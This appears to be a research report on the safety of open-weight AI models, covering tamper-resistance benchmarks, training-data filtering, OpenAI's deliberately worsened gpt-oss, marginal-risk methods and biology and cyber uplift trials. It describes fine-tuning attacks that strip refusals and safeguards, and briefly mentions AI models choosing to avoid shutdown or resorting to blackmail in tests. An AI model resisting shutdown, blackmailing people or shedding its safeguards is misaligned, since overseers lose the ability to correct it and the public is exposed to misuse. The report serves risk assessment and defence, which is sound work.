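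Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest outside test so far, *TamperBench*. They modified 21 open-weight models in nine ways, some hostile and some harmless, and tried many settings for each. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT's grader, and counted a modified model only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge. Without that condition, some results would have looked worse than they were. For example, one modification made Qwen3-8B appear very harmful, but the model was too impaired to help anyone much, since its accuracy on the knowledge test had fallen from 59% to 18%.

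Even with this condition, testers could push the scores of all 21 models above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with extra protection. Of these, TAR lowered the worst score the most, by 0.12. But before anyone tampered with it, the TAR model got only about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of its apparent safety may have come from being a worse model, since the grader also marks down vague and unconvincing answers.

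Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with the finished versions developers had trained from them, which gives a rough idea of how much safety training survives hostile modification. After such modification, the base version of Qwen3-4B scored 0.84 on average and the finished version 0.76, so some of the effect may have lasted. The finished Llama models usually scored higher than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers. Base models are a poor baseline for judging safety training, but the comparison shows no sign of a large lasting effect.

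If a test is too weak, researchers can report in good faith that a defence is durable when it isn't. In a further experiment, Hossain and colleagues weakened one of their tests and tuned a defence called Booster against the weak version. On Qwen3-8B, the harmfulness score after tampering fell from 0.56 to 0.07. When they ran the test at full strength, every version of the two defences in this experiment scored at least 0.82.

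Researchers also tend to test their defences against the kinds of modification they designed them to resist, and each team uses its own tests and scores. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that protected models failed simple, well-known tests that the defences' creators had not run. Defences have to meet a harder standard than most research does, because a single successful attack is enough to defeat them.

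Most of the models in *TamperBench* had 8 billion weights or fewer. Two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion, did no better in preliminary tests. Hossain and colleagues tested only safeguards that work through refusal, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A model that has learned to refuse requests still has the knowledge needed to answer them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. With filtering, developers remove text about a dangerous topic before they train the base model, which leaves little hidden knowledge for later retraining to recover. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge must teach it from scratch.

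*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8–9% of the total. A milder one used a small classifier to keep some harmless flagged documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

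O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models harmless multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. A model can get 46% of the standard set right by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. On tests of unrelated knowledge, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

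The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on harmless text quickly broke the added safeguards but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. Filtering could therefore prevent the accidental loss of protection as well as slow down an attacker.

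How much it would slow a determined attacker is uncertain. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not a lot, because someone able to run a hundred could run thousands more for little extra money. They think good training material would be harder to get. The fairly harmless material they used, together with its test questions, had cost its makers over $200,000. That cost might stop an isolated amateur but would be small for a government or a well-funded group.

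Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with Claude's help and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Another safeguard, added after training, made models bad at using such passages, but no combination of defences worked when testers also retrained the model.

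This is a serious limit for agents that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model, so the model would add little. That is reasonable for a fact on a web page but less convincing for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for and how to combine it. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own fields better than novices, but nobody has directly tested whether the same is true of large models.

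The same limit means that filtering hinders legitimate users less. A vaccine researcher and an attacker both get a model that lacks the filtered knowledge, but the researcher can give it the relevant papers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could, for the same reason, give trusted users access to a restricted library.

### Does filtering work for larger models and other dangers?

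The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small and much less capable than the leading ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provides some evidence about what happens as models grow. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, so that the rest of a useful page could be kept even if it mentioned medicine in passing.

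Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering out whole documents was less effective, with a fraction of about one thirtieth. On medical exam questions, the filtered models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. If this trend continued, filtering would help most with the large models that have the widest safety gap. But the largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards, and Casper and colleagues warn that larger models may learn more from the few dangerous passages that a filter misses.

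Rathi and Radford also tested a common worry about filtering training data, that a model must know about a danger to refuse requests about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did. A developer could therefore filter the data and also teach the model to refuse, and the filtering would still limit what the model knows if someone removed the refusals.

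Filtering training data seems to work much less well for habits than for knowledge. Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is more effective for broad fields than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique, and only a small share of its training text contains them, whereas it needs no special facts to be insulting or to go along with a bad request. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it than unfiltered ones, perhaps because they had never learned to recognise what they should avoid.

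Computer security is probably the hardest case for filtering, because a filter strict enough to hinder attackers could also make the model useless for defence. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. They also note that OpenAI tried a form of filtering on its open-weight model gpt-oss and found it ineffective. This suggests that the details matter, but developers rarely publish enough of them for anyone to work out what went wrong. The strong results for filtering therefore support it mainly as a protection against biological misuse, and don't show that it would have made a model like GLM-5.3 much safer.

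### Adding stories about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add text to the base model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AI behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one of them, about 1% of the training text was specially written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does the right thing.

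The researchers then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with a good option and a bad one that offered the AI some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions that matched situations in the added documents. It also fell from 40% to 6% on 1,503 questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model had not just memorised the right answers.

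| Change to the training text | Bad choices, matched questions | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Removed most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, but it lowered average scores on seven ordinary tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked nearly as well, so developers may not have to start from scratch.

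The effect of the good examples lasted through the instruction and safety training that followed. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model given the same later training without them. This makes the method a useful addition to ordinary safety training, and the result fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that stories about good AIs reduced blackmail.

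The tests were simple, however. A model that chose at random would pick the bad option 50% of the time, so the original 45% may reflect near-random choice more than a preference for bad options. Choosing an option in a quiz is also much easier than acting well during a long task, which these small models could not have attempted. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each main kind because of the cost, so they can't tell how much the results would vary by chance.

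There is also little evidence that the effect would survive someone trying to remove it. Tice and colleagues report that it persisted through harmless retraining, but it did not prevent the known problem of a model behaving badly in general after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The method also addresses a model's behavior rather than its knowledge, so a model that responds well to shutdown could still give dangerous information to a user who had removed its refusals.

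### What remains unsolved

Few developers say much about any of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released in 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI reported testing a hostile modification of its model before release, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Developers may have done more than they reported, but outsiders can't assess unreported work.

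Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems, in five groups:

| Area | Problems | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | 3 | Filtering text in many languages; finding out whether models can work out dangerous knowledge from harmless text |
| Tamper-resistant training | 3 | Making safeguards last without damaging the model; stopping a modified model from using dangerous information it looks up |
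| Testing modified models | 4 | Agreeing on which modifications to test; checking thousands of models at reasonable cost |
| Releasing in stages | 3 | Keeping part of a model on the developer's servers without outsiders reconstructing it |
| Tracing models | 3 | Marking a model so that the mark survives ordinary changes to its weights |

One idea in the second group is to teach a model false information about dangerous subjects, so that its answers would be useless to an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding documents with deliberate errors to the training data. It worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the questions about biological threats, perhaps because the documents made the models more familiar with the subject.

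The last group is about finding out what happens to a model after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* makes tracing a priority because developers can't rely on prevention alone once weights are public. But fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it can remove existing marks. With current methods, tracing the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

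The most important question for open release is whether any safeguard inside the weights can be a real barrier to misuse. Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear that one can. They also aren't sure that good training data is scarce enough to hold attackers back.

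## How is the added risk of an open release estimated?

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if a developer publishes a model's weights minus the expected harm if it does not:

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, with likelier outcomes counting more. A developer either publishes a model's weights or keeps them private, so nobody can observe the harm under both choices, and at least one of the two figures is always an estimate.

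Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt some kind of attack, that existing tools give each of them a 2% chance of success, and that each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $4 million a year. If a new open-weight model raises the chance to 3%, the expected harm rises to $6 million, so the marginal risk is $2 million a year. All 200 attackers may well switch to the new model, and every successful attack would then involve it, but attributing the full $6 million to the model would overstate the harm it adds by a factor of three.

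The release could also change the number of attackers or help defenders. If 50 more people attempt an attack because of the release, the expected harm is 250 × 0.03 × $1 million = $7.5 million, and the marginal risk is $3.5 million. If the release instead helps defenders enough to lower an attack's chance of success to 1.5%, the marginal risk is minus $1 million.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness against those of closed models and other existing technology. But Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish. Two analysts who agree about a model can still report different added risks if one compares it with a web search and the other with the best model already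 available for download.

### Six steps, applied to fake sexual images

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known method, which has six steps and is adapted from threat analysis in computer security. One of the paper's two worked examples is the use of AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here it is mostly individuals and online groups, who make images of people they know and of public figures.
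2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a Telegram bot built on older techniques had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Establish what defences exist. Social media companies can take the images down, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. Restricting the software itself is much harder, because it is already widespread and runs on ordinary computers.
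4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Users can adapt an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted version, people without any expertise can use it. Closed developers can enforce restrictions on such requests. By early 2024 there had been several real incidents with identifiable victims.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Nobody can recall models that run on a phone, but platforms and the police can act against versions made specially for this purpose and against the people who distribute the images. Anonymous and encrypted channels limit how well that works.
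6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will go on misusing the ones already released, and they may move to smaller platforms that remove less.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerably to this harm. They judged the marginal risk low for their other example, the automated search for flaws in software. Attackers and defenders had both used automated tools for years, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to find such flaws.

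That second conclusion dates from February 2024 and depended on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. At least the last assumption is now in doubt. Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 concerned the kind of ability that could change this balance, and Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. Because Kapoor and colleagues stated their assumptions, readers can easily see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

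Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies against the six steps. Each study dealt with a different kind of misuse, from scam emails to biological weapons. They found six of the seven incomplete, meaning that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk, but they do not say the six were wrong.

A study can look much more alarming than it should if it lacks a comparison. An open model may give accurate information about germs that could cause a pandemic, but a reader can't tell what that adds without knowing how much of the same information is on the web. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls an MIT study a "cautionary tale" because it didn't compare its results with those from closed models or web searches.

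A study that omits the comparison shows neither that the marginal risk is high nor that it is low. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. Anyone who compares publishing a model's weights with offering it through a hosted service has to check how well the host's defences work. In the invented example, if attackers could get around the host's filters often enough to succeed 2.8% of the time, publishing the weights would add only $0.4 million to the harm, because the hosted version would already have added $1.6 million.

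The method's creators acknowledge that it has gaps. It covers only risks that somebody has already thought of. It cannot weigh the risk of a release against its benefits, or count what people lose if the developer keeps the weights private. It also produces a structured argument, not a number, so two careful teams could complete all six steps and still disagree. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which is a reason to check their judgements of particular risks. The six steps, though, would be just as useful to someone who wanted to show that a release was dangerous.

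### OpenAI's test of a deliberately worsened gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports what OpenAI thought a malicious user could do with the larger model. Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI's researchers objected that this tests the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. So before releasing the weights, they tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could.

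They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they made one version of gpt-oss that refused almost no harmful requests and lost no general ability. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking, and never released any of them. Few novices could do this work themselves, so the results are closer to an upper limit on what a novice could achieve alone. However, a novice could download a modified copy shared by someone more skilled.

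For comparison, the researchers used three leading Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's own o3. In the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what an attacker might get from the real product by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. In the hacking tests, they used the ordinary product, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

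The table gives the results of OpenAI's four main biology tests for the version of gpt-oss trained to be as capable as possible in biology.

| What the test measured | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
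| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Explaining why an unpublished procedure went wrong | Worse | Clearly better than the others |

On the long-answer test, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing it alone would have shown no danger. The version modified to be more dangerous beat OpenAI's approximate baseline of 20% for human experts. But even that version did worse than the experts at finding errors in procedures.

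SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the worsened gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with access to a web browser.

Extra training made much less difference in computer security. The tests used puzzles from hacking competitions and five simulated networks. Scores on the professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase, and they stayed below o3's. On the simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early.

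The researchers also estimated how far persistence could make up for lack of skill. Repeated attempts at a puzzle tend to fail for the same reasons, so they added a correction, α, to the usual formula for k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

When α is below 1, each further attempt adds less than it would if the attempts were independent. The formula, fitted to their results, suggested that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws at home could make that many, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

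### Why OpenAI judged the added harm limited

OpenAI gave two reasons for thinking that the release would add little risk. The first was that even the worsened gpt-oss was weaker overall than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The second reason was that existing open-weight models scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability to what people could already download, but would not significantly advance the frontier.

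The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence about marginal risk than it looks. OpenAI's filters and account bans may stop an attacker who uses o3, but not one who has downloaded gpt-oss. If those safeguards work well, attackers can't readily use o3 for harm, so a slightly weaker model that they can download could still add a lot of risk. The comparison makes more sense as a check against a fixed limit, though the margin was thin. Outside reviewers described o3 as close to the "High" level, and OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer product, as having reached that level in biology.

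The comparison with other open-weight models is direct evidence about marginal risk and mostly supports OpenAI. The researchers did not give the Chinese models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. However, they also say gpt-oss itself might be more dangerous than their tests suggest, because their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and attackers might combine several models. Most of the biology tests were harmless substitutes for the dangerous work, and the study did not include an uplift trial.

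The study is good evidence that gpt-oss was not a large step beyond the open-weight models of August 2025. It is much weaker evidence that the step was harmless, because nobody knows how much a few more points on a biology test change the chance of an attack.

### A developer that judges itself

OpenAI wanted to publish gpt-oss, and it also chose the tests, the comparison models and the level that counts as too dangerous. But it asked outsiders to check the method, including METR, the evaluation organisation that is also reviewing the UK AISI incident. METR (2025) describes how the check went.

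METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 9. METR considered six especially urgent and judges that OpenAI carried out five of them and partly addressed the other. The review probably improved the study. METR had asked for further checks on the test about errors in laboratory procedures, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so its result could determine whether a model counted as "High". An earlier version of that test overestimated the models, and OpenAI corrected it and retested them all.

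OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model "High". OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore check how gpt-oss scored but not whether the score should have stopped the release.

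The scope of the review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI did not ask METR what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker retrained gpt-oss for legitimate purposes and then published the result. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked it to remove one factual reference, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

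None of this suggests that OpenAI distorted its results. It published evidence that its worsened model was in some respects the most capable open-weight model for biology, which a company trying to hide the risk would be unlikely to do. But readers still have to trust OpenAI on where the limit lies, which is the most important point.

### Five small steps

Comparison models also keep improving. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during OpenAI's study, too late for the SecureBio tests. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, the next developer could compare its own model with gpt-oss and report little added risk.

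Suppose testers give every model a danger score, and the highest score among open-weight models is 40. Developers agree not to publish a model that scores more than 5 points above the highest-scoring one already available. They then release five models in turn, each scoring 3 points above the previous highest. Each release stays within the limit, but together they raise the highest score by 15 points, an increase the rule would have prohibited in a single release.

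The arithmetic is the same for any number of releases. If s₀ is the starting score and sₙ the score after n releases, the separate increases add up to the whole distance:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₀

Limiting each term does not limit the sum, because n can keep growing. The table shows the same five models under two other rules. One allows at most 5 points above the original score of 40, and the other sets an absolute limit of 50.

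| Release | Score | Up to 5 points above the latest best | Up to 5 points above the original 40 | No higher than 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | Allowed (+3) | Allowed (+3) | Allowed |
| 2 | 46 | Allowed (+3) | Blocked (+6) | Allowed |
| 3 | 49 | Allowed (+3) | Blocked (+9) | Allowed |
| 4 | 52 | Allowed (+3) | Blocked (+12) | Blocked |
| 5 | 55 | Allowed (+3) | Blocked (+15) | Blocked |

A fixed starting point stops the drift, but it goes out of date. If a developer that ignores the rule publishes a model that scores 60, blocking one that scores 46 protects almost nobody and prevents any good it would have done. Developers also share the 5 points, so once the first has used 3, only 2 are left for all the others, however careful they are. Updating the starting point every year or two could keep it realistic, but the drift returns if the updates are frequent enough.

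An absolute limit doesn't depend on who publishes first, but someone must decide which score is too dangerous, and test scores don't translate into deaths or financial losses. A badly set limit either needlessly keeps useful models from the public or permits the disaster it was meant to prevent. It can also block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download. A limit that was right one year may be wrong the next, for example because software companies have learned to fix flaws faster.

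Using two rules together would avoid the worst of these problems. A comparison with existing models shows whether withholding a particular model would achieve anything, and an absolute limit catches risk that builds up through many small increases. OpenAI's researchers similarly advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, warning that a series of open-weight releases could reach high or critical levels of danger without any one of them being a clear jump. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound. The two rules can still conflict when a model is over the limit but no more dangerous than those already public, and the decision then depends partly on who has the burden of proof.

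Estimates of marginal risk can also leave out harm when several developers work at once. Each can truthfully argue that its own release adds almost nothing, because a rival will soon publish something just as capable. If five developers all reason this way, all five models come out, and each of the five estimates omits most of the harm. The argument has some merit, because a release that comes three months before an equally capable rival adds only about three months' worth of harm. Rivals do move fast. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on average. But a developer can't know in advance that a rival will publish, and the rival may be watching to see what the developer does.

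### RAND's review of 37 model families

Most developers don't seem to have done the tests that a good estimate would need. In May 2026, the US research organisation RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria for proportional evaluation, and most met none.

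Developers designed most of today's safety tests for closed models, and Paskov and colleagues argue that these tests miss risk factors specific to open-weight models. The criteria are meant to fill that gap, so they concern how a developer tested a model, not how dangerous the model is. A small, weak model could fail all four and still be harmless, and a developer could test a dangerous model thoroughly, pass all four and publish it anyway.

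The result fits the finding by Casper and colleagues that, among the developers of ten popular model families from 2025, only OpenAI reported testing a hostile modification before release. Stephen Casper helped write both reviews, so they are not fully independent. But they agree closely enough that it is fairly safe to conclude that, for most open-weight models now in circulation, nobody has published the information needed to estimate the marginal risk, which could be large or close to zero.

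### The framework of November 2026

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai have proposed a way to fill this gap. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues recommend that developers do two analyses before publishing a model's weights. A worst-case analysis tests what an attacker could get out of the model after modifying it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A marginal analysis compares the model with existing tools and with closed models. They also recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change, for instance to the training data or to the tools the model can use.

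Tse and colleagues consider four things together when deciding whether a model is too risky: where and how people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They consider the risk too high when the first three outweigh the fourth, so the same model could become acceptable or unacceptable as society's defences change. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't add safeguards later or shut out individual users. They recommend a holistic judgement and don't give a formula.

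The judgement puts each model into one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody removes the safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages, for example by starting with approved researchers or offering the model only through a hosted service while it assesses the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If it finds out only after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the weights are already public, and only measures elsewhere in society can still help.

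Tse and colleagues give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Approved security partners tested it first, then more people got access through a hosted service, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This account comes from Z.ai's own statement. Releasing in stages gives defenders useful time to prepare, but that protection ends when the weights are published, and Anthropic later found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass. As with gpt-oss, the developer decided for itself that the model was ready.

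The framework only partly addresses the problem of small steps. Tse and colleagues repeat the warning that acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable total, and they ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. They also set red lines, which work like the absolute limit in the example. But the amount of testing they recommend depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones. A model that surpasses them should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

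That rule saves effort and protects small developers from requirements that make no sense for weak models, but it also ties the amount of testing to a moving baseline. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 for danger and a new open-weight model scores 58. The open model gets thorough testing because the scores are so close. Two years later, the best closed model scores 100 and a new open-weight model scores 75. The new open model is much more dangerous than the earlier one, but it would qualify for lighter testing because it is well below the frontier. A developer could avoid this by basing the amount of testing on what the worsened model can do, and using the gap with closed models only to estimate how much risk the release would add.

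## What do tests of biological and cyber misuse show?

Researchers have found stronger evidence of dangerous ability in computer security than in biology. By August 2026, an open-weight model could turn known software flaws into working attacks about as often as the best closed model could in April. In the largest laboratory trial in biology, novices with AI models finished the work no more often than novices with only the internet, but the trial was too small to rule out that the models doubled the completion rate. Computer security is also easier to test, because a computer can run a model's attack code and check whether it works. Measuring how much a model helps with laboratory work takes many people several weeks.

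### From written plans to a real laboratory

RAND and OpenAI each published an early study in January 2024. RAND asked small teams to plan a biological attack, some using only the internet and others using a language model as well. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, written questions about creating a biological threat. People with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but chance could explain both differences. The models tested are now far out of date, and neither study involved laboratory work.

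Anthropic later ran its own trials of whether Claude helped novices with the early stages of acquiring a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 helped enough to contribute to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. It also notes that earlier uplift studies sometimes had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial from the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

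The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, where they worked alone on five harmless tasks that together stood in for making a virus. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick materials from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

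The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The success rate with AI was therefore 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

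Other measures suggested that AI was useful. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but excluding the others after random assignment can unbalance the groups, so I would not rely on that result.

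The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22. They pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, helped fund the trial. Those companies would presumably welcome a finding of little uplift. But an independent statistician did the random assignment, and the researchers fixed their analysis plan before they knew who had used AI, which left little room for bias in the main result.

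### Why 153 people were too few

The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A group of experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The work was much harder than either estimate implied, and a trial with so few successes can detect only a very large effect.

A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

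Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 5% to 10%, n is about 435 per group, or 870 people in all, nearly six times as many as Active Site recruited. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement and would need about 340 per group. With 76 people in each group, the success rate would have to rise from 5% to about 20% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

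The trial is good evidence against the most dramatic claims about AI in mid-2025, such as a tenfold rise in what novices can do, but poor evidence against a doubling. A doubling would matter a great deal, because it would double the expected harm if nothing else changed.

Recruiting 870 people for eight weeks would be expensive, but researchers can learn more from fewer people by measuring steps that a fair number will complete. For example, detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of people who complete a step takes about 97 people per group.

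### Novices at a computer

The results are very different when the work is done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, who mostly worked at the data company Scale AI and at SecureBio, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some novices used several leading models from the first half of 2025, and others used only the internet.

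Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is a ratio of odds, so it makes the effect sound somewhat larger than it was. They report that accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so novices with AI got roughly three and a half times as many answers right. An accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which is an accuracy of about 18%.

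That is still a large effect, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored an average of 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without. Experts without AI scored 0.222, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with experts is less informative than the comparison between novices.

The study had only 57 participants, and only ten of them, from subjects such as English and philosophy, did the written tasks. Those ten alternated between working with and without AI, which controls for differences in ability but is not random assignment. The other 47 knew how to program, and most did one long task, either with or without AI.

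On one long task, AI made no clear difference. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534). The models may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right information, which would fit the argument that a search tool could replace some of what a model knows. This task is a weak test of that idea, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

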